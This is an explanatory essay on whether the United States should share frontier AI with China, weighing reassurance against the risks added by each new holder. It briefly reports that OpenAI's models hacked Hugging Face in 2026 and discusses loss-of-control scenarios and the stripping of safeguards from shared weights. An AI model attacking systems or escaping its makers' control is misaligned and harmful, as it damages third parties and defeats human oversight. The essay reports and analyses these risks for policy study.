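# Sharing frontier AI with a rival state: reassurance against added catastrophic risk

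## What it means to share frontier AI with a rival state

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A state that leads in frontier AI could share some or all of its capability with a rival so that the rival has less reason to fear domination. Writers on international security consider such sharing one possible way to keep an AI race from ending in war. But sharing also gives dangerous capabilities to more actors, some of whom may be less careful. In what follows, the leader is the state ahead in AI, the laggard is the state behind it, and the capability gap is the distance between them. Reassurance is any action that lowers a rival's fear of attack or domination.

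### The security dilemma

The case for reassurance starts from an old problem in international relations. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, each have 100 combat aircraft, and generals on both sides believe that an attacker wins with three aircraft against two. Neither country wants a war, but A is unsure about B and buys 30 more aircraft to be safe. A now has 130, only 20 short of the 150 that B's generals think it would need to win, and they can't tell from the new aircraft that A bought them for defence. So B buys 40, which leaves A behind, and A buys again. Both countries have spent a lot, and neither is safer than before.

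The danger is greater if B's factories cannot keep up. Its generals may reason that A will pass 150 within the year, and that war today is better than war or surrender later. An attack made for that reason is called preventive because it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack responds to one that seems imminent. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor is a standard example of a preventive attack.

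The best-known analysis of this trap, the security dilemma, is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis argued that its severity depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence, and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. With AI, they are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner patch them or break in. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe describe AI's civilian and military uses as often functionally identical. Inspectors would have to look deep into a state's military and economic secrets to check which is which.

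### Decisive strategic advantage

Whether AI favours the attacker is harder to say. The hardest part of that argument concerns a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its owner could impose its will on all others and keep that position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) list some proposed routes to such a lead, including new weapons, devastating cyber-attacks and very skilful influence operations. They doubt that any of these would be enough, because the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below a disastrous level. Against a nuclear power, that would require meeting a set of demanding technical conditions at once.

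James Fearon, a political scientist who also writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is even more doubtful. He argues that a disarming first strike would be enormously complex and impossible to rehearse in the real world, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, cut its systems off from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. On this view, even a state with a massive economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

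That may well be right, but a laggard's leaders may not believe it. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear that a rival is close to a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if the strike is a technical fantasy. Such fears also do not depend on governments taking over the AI companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated a private firm's success with AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google-owned DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

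Patell and Guest also distinguish three things an adversary may be unsure about: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten other countries' survival. Suppose, for illustration, that the leaders of a lagging state put the first at 30%, the second at 50% if the first holds, and the third at 40% if both do. Multiplying these, they would see a 6% chance that their state faces such a threat, which a government might find intolerable. Sharing capability mainly lowers the second probability, because a state without a lead has no decisive advantage to use, while promises of restraint can lower the third.

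A state that is behind in AI and afraid of the leading state might respond in two dangerous ways. It might attack, either openly with missiles or covertly through sabotage, hacking or assassination, where the victim may not be sure whom to blame. Or it might rush to deploy its own AI systems before making them safe. Patell and Guest mention this second response only in a note, but it is important here because it means that fear of the leading state can raise the risk of an accident as well as the risk of war. Published views on the likelihood of a preventive attack range from very unlikely to quite likely.

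### Forms of sharing

"Sharing" covers several different acts, which differ most in what the recipient keeps if the leading state later changes its mind. They are listed below roughly in order of how much they give the recipient, starting with the least.

Safety methods are techniques for testing a model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring it while it works and guarding it against theft. A recipient can use them to make its own systems safer. The leader can't take back a method once the recipient understands it, but would usually have little reason to want to. One exception is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its training. It was developed partly as safety research and then helped to make chatbots good enough to sell.

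With hosted access, the model stays on its developer's computers. The recipient sends requests and receives answers, and the developer can monitor, limit or end that use. This makes hosted access close to fully reversible, but a customer can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and keep the capability it gains after the account closes. According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Chinese developers' growing use of distillation could undercut American restrictions on chip sales. Developers can hinder distillation with some success. Safeguards against it are part of the reason that the Chinese company Z.ai is late with its next flagship model, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A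 developer also cannot undo the use a customer has already made of the model's answers. If an answer revealed a software flaw, for example, the customer will still know about it after access ends.

Hosted access is also weak reassurance because the leader can switch it off in a crisis, leaving the rival with little protection in the situation it fears. Similarly, among more extensive forms of sharing, those that reassure the rival most tend to be the ones the leader cannot reverse.

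Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips to run it can use the model without the developer's knowledge, retrain it for new purposes and make it stop refusing dangerous requests. The recipient becomes a holder, meaning a state or organisation that can run a given frontier system on its own terms. The leader cannot take the copy back. But if the leader keeps working, the capability gap opens again within months, so a leader that wants lasting parity has to share each new model.

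Sharing training know-how gives away more, because it lets the recipient build the next model itself. This know-how includes how to choose and clean data, how to keep a very large training run from failing, and which of many plausible ideas turned out to be a waste of money. People carry it in their heads, so the state that shared it cannot take it back, although it goes out of date as methods change.

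In joint development, the two states or their companies build systems together. The recipient gets know-how and perhaps weights. It also sees what the leader is working on, which bears directly on its fear of a surprise. Either side can leave, but its people keep what they learned. The partners could instead keep the weights at a guarded site where neither can run the model alone, which would be closer to hosted access under shared control.

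Computing power, the specialised chips that train and run models, ranks at the top of the scale even though a chip contains no AI. It may be the most valuable thing to share with a recipient that already has able engineers, because it speeds up everything they do. Moonshot AI, another leading Chinese developer, expects the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad, according to people who spoke to The Business Times. The leader can cut off rented chips overnight but cannot recover chips it has sold, although those soon become outdated. In both cases the recipient keeps any model it has already trained.

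### One rival or everyone

When a leader gives model weights to one rival government, only that government gains them at first. The risk of onward spread (the passage of the capability to third parties by theft, sale, leak or publication) then depends on how well the recipient guards its copy and what it chooses to do with it. Publishing weights on the internet makes them available immediately to everyone with the hardware to run them, which may include criminal groups and states that no one intended to reassure.

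The distinction between sharing AI with a rival and releasing it to the public is less firm for the United States and China, because many Chinese developers publish their weights. Know-how shared with China in confidence could end up in a model that anyone can download. The public already has access to much of what frontier models can do. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI.

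Some people think wide publication makes the world safer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Clément Delangue, who runs the company, told the UN Security Council that his team first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the attempt, so it fought off the attack with an open Chinese model (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). This is one incident, and Delangue's business depends on open models, but it shows that restrictions can also hinder defenders.

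### What could go wrong

Three kinds of catastrophe are at issue. The first is the deliberate misuse of AI to do great harm. Fearon takes this more seriously than war between great powers, and worries in particular that AI could let individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or radiological weapons.

An accident can happen without any such intention. The most extreme kind is a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that this is already happening among commercial developers.

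The remaining danger is that the shifting balance of power causes a war, either through a preventive attack or because one side misjudges what the other has. Sarah Kreps worries more about misjudgment. She thinks the dangerous period is the long, uncertain one before very powerful AI arrives, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable than a slow one. Brundage thinks the speed itself is the danger. The disagreement matters because sharing may make a leader's capability easier for a rival to see, but may also speed up the rival's work.

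Sharing frontier AI raises some of these risks and lowers others. It adds another organisation that could misuse the system or lose control of it, but a reassured rival has less reason to attack. Sharing could make accidents more or less likely, because it adds a developer that might have one but reduces the hurry that causes them.

### The United States and China in December 2026

The United States leads China in frontier AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models behind them and commentators arguing over whether the gap is weeks or months. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, while China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3%. American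 companies keep most of their frontier models closed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access in China, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Washington bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and in November it moved against the renting of such chips through data centres in other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). China shares more, because its developers publish model weights that anyone, including Americans, can download. Exchange between the two governments is mostly talk. They held a first dialogue on AI in September and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported, but Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing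 need a habit* that the Washington summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement.

### The question for an analyst

China already has strong models and will have stronger ones next year, so the risk added by sharing should be measured against what China would have anyway. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the like. The paper is about whether American companies could slow down without China catching up, but the division is useful here too. If the rival would reach a given level by itself in seven months, sharing the weights of a model at that level brings the dangers of an extra holder forward by seven months. That could still matter a great deal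 if defenders need the time to patch software or prepare for an engineered disease.

What the rival would have without sharing also depends on the leader's other policies. Z.ai had hoped to release its delayed model by the end of 2026, but the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A rule like that delays the point at which another state has frontier AI, but it also widens the gap, which may give the rival more to fear. The analyst therefore has to consider misuse, accident and war together, and judge whether sharing raises or lowers the total chance of catastrophe compared with what the rival will have anyway.

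## The case for sharing: equal capability removes the reason to fear

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, have made one of the most detailed cases for sharing frontier AI with a rival. They set it out in two 2025 essays for Lawfare, an American website on law and national security. Their central argument is that the United States and China would both be safer if they obtained very powerful AI at the same time, because the balance of power between them would stay roughly where it is. To achieve this, they want the two countries to run the world's best AI laboratory together.

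### Why racing is dangerous

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) respond to Americans who saw a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a reason to race harder. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has all ten miles to go, may be wise to run. If both runners start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should cancel it.

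The worse it is to lose, the better the odds must be to justify racing. Suppose a runner thinks death is nine times as bad as the prize is good. If p is the chance of winning, running beats cancelling only when p > 9 × (1 − p), or when p is above 90%. In a level race the chance is 50%, so the runner should prefer to cancel. A government that dreads foreign domination much more than it wants to dominate others should reason the same way.

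Goldstein and Salib admit that the AI race has no finish line and that a lead may compound. If AI speeds up the building of better AI, each step ahead is worth more than the last, so a state that is well ahead has good reason to keep going. They reply that two states near a tie gain least from each step, because the other can match it. That is a fair answer for a tie, but the United States has been ahead by several months on average, and a few months could be worth a great deal once AI starts to improve itself. The footrace argument therefore gives a leader less reason to share as its lead grows.

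Goldstein and Salib's other argument against racing, in their later essay *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), does not depend on a tie. They argue that a large lead is risky for the leader too, because of the danger of preventive attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons to doubt that such an attack would come. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. But they add that a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war unlikely in absolute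 terms. They think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop someone else from getting one. Sharing would reduce that risk too, since a leader that has chosen to share has no monopoly to defend.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, the racers' main assumption that the first state with superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks) would have a decisive military advantage. If so, the leader can avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals haven't noticed what is at stake, don't know about its progress, or think they can still win. In the first case, there is no race to win. The second is difficult to achieve because huge data centres and many researchers are hard to hide. The third requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

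Katzke and Futerman also describe a dilemma about spying. If a rival can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears, but if it can't, the rival has more reason to attack. Someone who favours sharing could conclude that a leader likely to lose its secrets anyway should give them up openly and get something in return. Katzke and Futerman instead favour an agreement, with verification, under which neither side builds superintelligence.

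### Why share instead of disarming?

Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament because a state that gave up a frontier model would also lose its civilian benefits. When the United States and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals under the New START treaty, they gave up weapons and could spend the money on something better. But the same AI system that helps an army could also cure diseases, speed up science and make a country rich.

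This argument works well against giving up advanced AI altogether, but it is weaker against a narrower limit that would leave today's models in use, such as a ban on superintelligence alone or a delay of a few years. Katzke and Futerman have that kind of limit in mind, and they think a project to build superintelligence would be easy to tell apart from most civilian work on AI.

Sharing is an alternative to disarming because a state that gives a rival its AI model still has the model, whereas giving away half its fleet would leave it with only half. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) projected that the leading training run of 2026 would cost about $1.1 billion. Copying the trained model costs almost nothing. The leader can therefore raise the laggard to its own level of capability whenever it likes, and Goldstein and Salib argue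 that if it always does so, neither side can gain a decisive advantage from having the best AI.

Copying a model uses up no resources, but the leader still gives up its lead, which may be what it values most, and its companies may lose customers. Parity also lasts only while the leader shares each new model, so the laggard's safety depends on the leader's continued good behaviour.

### The joint laboratory

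Goldstein and Salib think a promise to share would fail because either state could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one, and the other would have no way of knowing. If the two states instead jointly own the best laboratory, each knows that it has the best model because it helped to make it.

The laboratory would merge a top American developer with a top Chinese one; for example, OpenAI and DeepSeek could become OpenSeek. An American and a Chinese chief executive would run it together, and the two countries would control it equally and split its profits equally through tax. It would train one base model and tune it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values.

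The two countries would also split inference compute, the computing power used to run models rather than train them, roughly equally. Otherwise one country might run 10,000 times as many copies of the same model as the other, and equal access would mean very little. Goldstein and Salib do not say whether each government would hold the model weights. But an equal split makes most sense if each runs its own copy, since hosted access would leave one side afraid that the other would cut it off.

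Abecassis and colleagues call the equal split of computing power perhaps their most ambitious demand, and the Epoch AI figures they reproduce support that description. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and China had about 231,000. An equal division would give each country 655,000, so the United States would have to give up almost 40% of what it had. If only the laboratory's own chips were divided, the United States would give up far fewer, but it could then run the shared model on its other chips too and keep most of its advantage.

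The laboratory also has to stay ahead of its competitors, which include other American companies. Goldstein and Salib want both governments to channel their AI investments into it. Keeping up would take a lot of money. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. An older proposal would avoid this competition by banning it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) would allow only one institution in the world to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other such work.

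### Who would join?

Attracting researchers is probably the easier part. Goldstein and Salib would offer them the highest pay, the best colleagues and the most computing power. American and Chinese researchers already work together more than those of any other two countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). The paper also cites Microsoft's research laboratory in China, where a team introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a design that greatly advanced the field. But Microsoft was not working on a state secret, and a government might not clear the same people for OpenSeek.

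Beijing has at least expressed support for cooperation on AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to be "a symphony of international cooperation" and promoted a new World AI Cooperation Organization, as Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a leading Beijing university, wants the two countries to work together on developing AI as well as governing it. Neither statement is an offer to merge laboratories. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. If they are right, a joint laboratory might draw China into a project it would not have started by itself.

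Washington would be much harder to persuade. Donald Trump says the United States leads China in AI and will stay ahead. As Rendall and colleagues note, the American government has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But it still bans the sale of its most advanced chips, and sharing the best models would go much further. No one appears to have published a direct reply to Goldstein and Salib, but a critic of a related plan has described the political problem well. That plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a July 2026 scenario in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040. After a pause, frontier companies would have to publish their algorithms, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility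 for Political Feasibility*, objects that access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing but are also what Washington is most likely to refuse. A joint laboratory would offer China even more than *AI 2040* does.

One way to win Washington's support is to offer China less. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that a group of American allies found a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. The United States would have 52% of the votes. China could join later by buying shares, but even buying all of the 23% on sale to newcomers would not let it block a major decision, which takes two-thirds of the votes. Countries that stayed out and stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access to hosted AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.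 Washington might accept this plan, but China would still depend on a system under American control, so it would have much the same reason to fear as before.

Forethought also suggests that governments would accept far more unusual arrangements if they believed AI was about to improve itself explosively. They might, but the same belief would make winning alone look more valuable, so it could push an American president toward sharing or away from it.

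### Secret projects

Each side would still worry that the other had a better model hidden somewhere. Goldstein and Salib answer that the two governments would only have to make sure that no project was ahead of the joint laboratory, not watch every project. The best models need data centres too large to hide easily. They argue that a more efficient training method doesn't change this, because the same method would produce an even better model on a larger cluster.

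NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, predicts that the United States would more or less obey an AI agreement because its courts enforce treaties, while the Communist Party would make sure that China did not. It likens China's expected conduct to Germany's under the Treaty of Versailles. Rendall and colleagues raise a technical difficulty for every country, which is that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

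Cheating on a joint laboratory is in one way harder than cheating on a pause, because a secret project would have to overtake the laboratory, whereas under a pause it would only have to keep going. But the cheater would start with the laboratory's newest model and with people who know how to build the next one, so it would need only a small advance to get ahead. The other side would probably have time to notice and catch up if progress is steady, but it might not if AI is improving itself quickly.

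### If one side leaves with the model

Neither essay discusses what would happen if the partnership broke up. If both countries had their own copies of the AI, they would still be equally capable on the day they split. But they would fight over the unfinished next model, the staff and the data centres. The country with most of the data centres on its soil could seize them.

Forethought's plan contains two defences against this, both intended to constrain the United States. All the founding states would have kill switches for the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted weights, which nobody could unlock without the cooperation of two-thirds of the founders. With only two partners, each would have a veto. OpenSeek could protect an unfinished model this way, but not one it had already delivered, because a government would get little reassurance from an AI it needed its rival's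 permission to run.

### More time for safety, and fewer risky experiments

Goldstein and Salib also expect a joint laboratory to lower the risk of losing control of AI, because neither side would need to cut corners on safety to keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, agree that racing increases this risk and want rivals to develop safety techniques together. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks a loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues as it is, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

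Katzke and Futerman add that if the racers are right that AI could give one state a decisive advantage, AI would also be harder to control. A state could probably gain such an advantage only if AI improved extremely fast, since otherwise rivals would keep up. Control methods that worked on one model might then fail on a far stronger one a few weeks later, with little time to invent new ones.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that some supporters of racing reply that safety research also needs speed, because researchers learn most from the strongest models. A joint laboratory could meet that objection fairly well, because its safety researchers would have access to the strongest model in the world, with no rival government about to overtake them.

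Unlike handing over weights, sharing through a joint laboratory may also reduce the number of places where people build untested systems. A single programme could run the most dangerous experiments once, instead of two national programmes each running them. ITIF's *China US Can Compete and Cooperate on AI* (2025) makes the more modest claim that joint research, joint testing and shared incident reports would cut duplicated work and prevent accidents without a merger.

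The gain in safety has limits. A laboratory that must stay ahead can slow down only by the length of its lead, so if Google were four months behind, OpenSeek could delay by at most four months out of caution. Because both countries' versions would come from one base model, a hidden fault in that model would reach both armies and both economies at once.

### A check on any one government

The third danger Katzke and Futerman describe, after war and loss of control, is a seizure of power inside the state that wins the race, even if that state keeps control of its AI. A system that could overpower every foreign army could also overpower the rest of the country that built it. One company, the head of a project or part of the security services might control it, which would make a successful coup far more likely and leave democracy dependent on the goodwill of a few people. Racing makes this worse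 because it requires speed and secrecy, which leave the public no say.

Rendall and colleagues use a similar argument against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to beat dictators in the AI race. They warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside America.

Sharing would deal with the foreign half of this problem, because a ruler in Washington or Beijing who wanted to dominate the world would face an equal. Sharing would do less at home, because a Chinese copy of a model does not protect American voters from an American president. The joint laboratory might help a little, since its foreign managers would notice if a faction tried to take it over. Forethought similarly argues that members of a coalition are likely to insist on checks and balances because each fears the others. But Forethought has democracies in mind, and a full share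 of frontier AI could make it easier for the Chinese government to control its own people.

Other countries would have their own reasons to worry. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful compared with any one of its member states, and a state outside the project would be weaker still. If OpenSeek kept the United States and China level, it could put both far ahead of Russia, which has a large nuclear arsenal and would then have the same reason to fear its rivals that China had before sharing.

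## The case against sharing: each new holder can cause a catastrophe

Opponents of sharing argue that a frontier model is dangerous wherever it runs, so each new holder adds a place where a catastrophe can begin. They can accept that a rival is afraid and that fear can start a war, and still object on these grounds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a joint frontier project for the United States and its allies, applies this kind of worry directly to China. It considers adversaries unlikely to be invited, because their presence would create an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft. Most of the case against sharing, though, comes from work on the spread of dangerous technology in general, and parts of it are much stronger arguments against publishing a model than against giving it to one more state.

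### Adding up the risks

Suppose each holder has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a single holder does not cause one is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n holders does is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose each holder independently has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1.99% with two holders and 9.6% with ten. Over ten years, it is 9.6% with one holder and 18.2% with two. The 1% is invented, but for any small probability the total is close to that probability times the number of holders, so going from one holder to two nearly doubles the danger. Publication could raise the number of holders into the thousands, and some of them would want to do harm.

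Holders also differ in how careful they are. If the leader's yearly risk is 1% and the recipient's is 5%, the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or 5.95%. Even if the leader halved its own risk, the total would only fall to about 5.5%. An analyst should therefore care more about who the recipient is than about the number of holders.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses a similar calculation for the chance of at least one undetected nuclear weapons programme, but acknowledges that real proliferation decisions are not truly independent. Two copies of one model would be even more closely linked. Suppose half of each holder's 1% risk comes from a hidden flaw in the model, which would affect every copy at once, and half from the holder's own mistakes. The probability of a catastrophe with two holders is then about 1.5% instead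 of 2%. If all the risk came from the shared flaw, a second holder would increase the damage but not the probability.

A bigger weakness of the formula is that it treats p as fixed. Goldstein and Salib expect sharing to lower p, because neither side would need to hurry. If the rival would otherwise have nothing comparable, the formula implies that two holders are safer than one only if each has roughly half the risk that the single holder had. That is a large reduction, though a smaller one is enough if the rival will soon have a similar system of its own.

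Sharing adds risk even if the leader is more careless than the recipient. If the leader's risk of causing a catastrophe is 5% and the recipient's is 1%, sharing raises the total from 5% to 5.95%. Some people object that the leader is no safer than the recipient, and they have a point, given that OpenAI's own models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. The leader's carelessness does undermine the idea that its lead keeps everyone safe. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a state can only have a decisive strategic advantage if it stays in control of its AI. Anyone who doubts that it can should also place less value on preserving its lead.

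### The most optimistic actor decides

Adding holders can increase the danger even if all of them have good intentions. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take some step alone, such as publishing a discovery. Each member wants to act only if the step would do more good than harm, and each estimates this with some random error. If the step is harmful, most members may see that, but the one who most overestimates its value can still take it, and the others are affected too. Armstrong (2016) introduces *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

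In the paper's main example, the true value of the step is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single actor wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, because that is how often the error exceeds 1. The chance that at least one actor wrongly goes ahead is 29% with two actors and about 50% with four. The formula is the same as for accidents, except that p is the chance of a mistaken judgement.

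Bostrom and colleagues give a nuclear example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. The case shows that a secret can get out if just one group that knows it believes publishing it will do good. But the magazine was not one of the four governments, so the case is weak evidence that a fifth government would have given the secret away.

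The story of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, is closer to the AI race. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

The unilateralist's curse can affect the initial decision to share. Several American companies have frontier models, and if each could decide for itself, the one most optimistic about China would in effect decide for all of them. Washington can prevent this by reserving the decision for itself. But once the recipient has the model, it can make its own decisions, including whether to publish the model.

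A new holder can also block a pause in dangerous AI work, which needs everyone's agreement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that the spread of AI raises the risk of losing control because more actors at the frontier make a joint pause harder to arrange. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt AI development.

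As remedies, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members of a group pool what they know, hold a majority vote, or each require a larger estimated benefit before acting alone. In one of their examples, an actor should go ahead only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 when there is one other actor, or 1 when there are three others. Washington and Beijing could adopt a simpler rule that neither publishes a shared model without the other's consent, but thousands of anonymous holders could not make such an agreement.

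Critics think the curse is less serious than it looks. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility suffer from it less, so it should not be treated as a flaw that afflicts any group of actors, however they reason. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what we now call progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Their examples include Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures.

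Past successes are limited comfort when a single failure could kill millions. But the model also fits two rival governments poorly. It assumes that everyone acts for the common good, whereas governments mostly act for themselves. It also assumes that errors are independent, whereas officials who read the same test results will often make the same mistake. The curse is a modest worry when one state is added but a serious one with publication.

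### A thief needs only one copy

Each recipient also has to guard its copy of the model, and thieves will look for the copy with the worst protection. Suppose they have a 2% chance per year of stealing the leader's copy and a 10% chance of stealing the recipient's. The chance that someone steals the model in a given year is then about 12%, and most of what the leader spends on security is wasted.

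Sharing is risky even among allies. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell similar bodies in other countries, and warns that a leak becomes more likely as more actors receive the information. Leaked model weights could reach a competing state or a malicious group. Sharing safety tests carries some of the same danger, because testers often have to learn how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, and a criminal could use that knowledge too.

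A stolen copy of a frontier model is valuable because it spares the thief the expense of training, so a criminal group without the means to train a model might well be able to run a stolen one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk.

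All of this matters most when the AI is transferred to one state and otherwise kept secret, because nobody needs to steal it once it has been published.

A supporter of sharing may reply that the rival will get the technology anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as secretive as Los Alamos, where scientists designed those bombs, and that rival teams would stay close behind.

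If so, sharing adds danger only until the rival would have caught up anyway. If the recipient's risk of causing a catastrophe is 5% a year and it would have matched the model in seven months, the added risk is about 2.9%, though it would recur with each new model the leader shared. Sharing weights also gives the rival a finished system, whereas spies tend to bring home ideas that their own side must still turn into one.

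### Nobody can recall a copy

Barnett lists the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. He considers the spread of AI chips difficult to reverse and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Because software is easy to copy, a state that had deleted every copy of a model might have no way to convince others that it had. The leading state would therefore gain little from a rival's promise to return the weights if relations soured.

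Barnett also defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that can speed up the building of more dangerous successors and models that someone could make dangerous by modifying them. A test showing that a model can't help anyone make a weapon would therefore not be enough to show that the leader can safely share it.

Modification is a particular concern because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards without being observed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that people may also find ways to make a model much more capable after its release, so the tests that justified the release may have understated the risk.

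A cautious leading state has a reason to wait, because if it refuses to share this year it can still share next year, but it can't withdraw weights it has already sent. This argument is sound but incomplete. A war is just as irreversible, and waiting is also risky if the rival's fear is growing quickly.

Engineers might be able to keep some control over a model after it is shared. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists two possibilities: models that run only on particular hardware and models that resist retraining for new dangerous purposes. These locks might stop a small criminal group, but a rival government with plenty of time and expert staff is much more likely to break them. If it couldn't, it would still partly depend on the leading state, so sharing would reassure it less.

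### Deterring states and disarming terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a plan with three parts: stopping the spread of dangerous AI, deterrence, and competitiveness, which includes measures such as making AI chips at home. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

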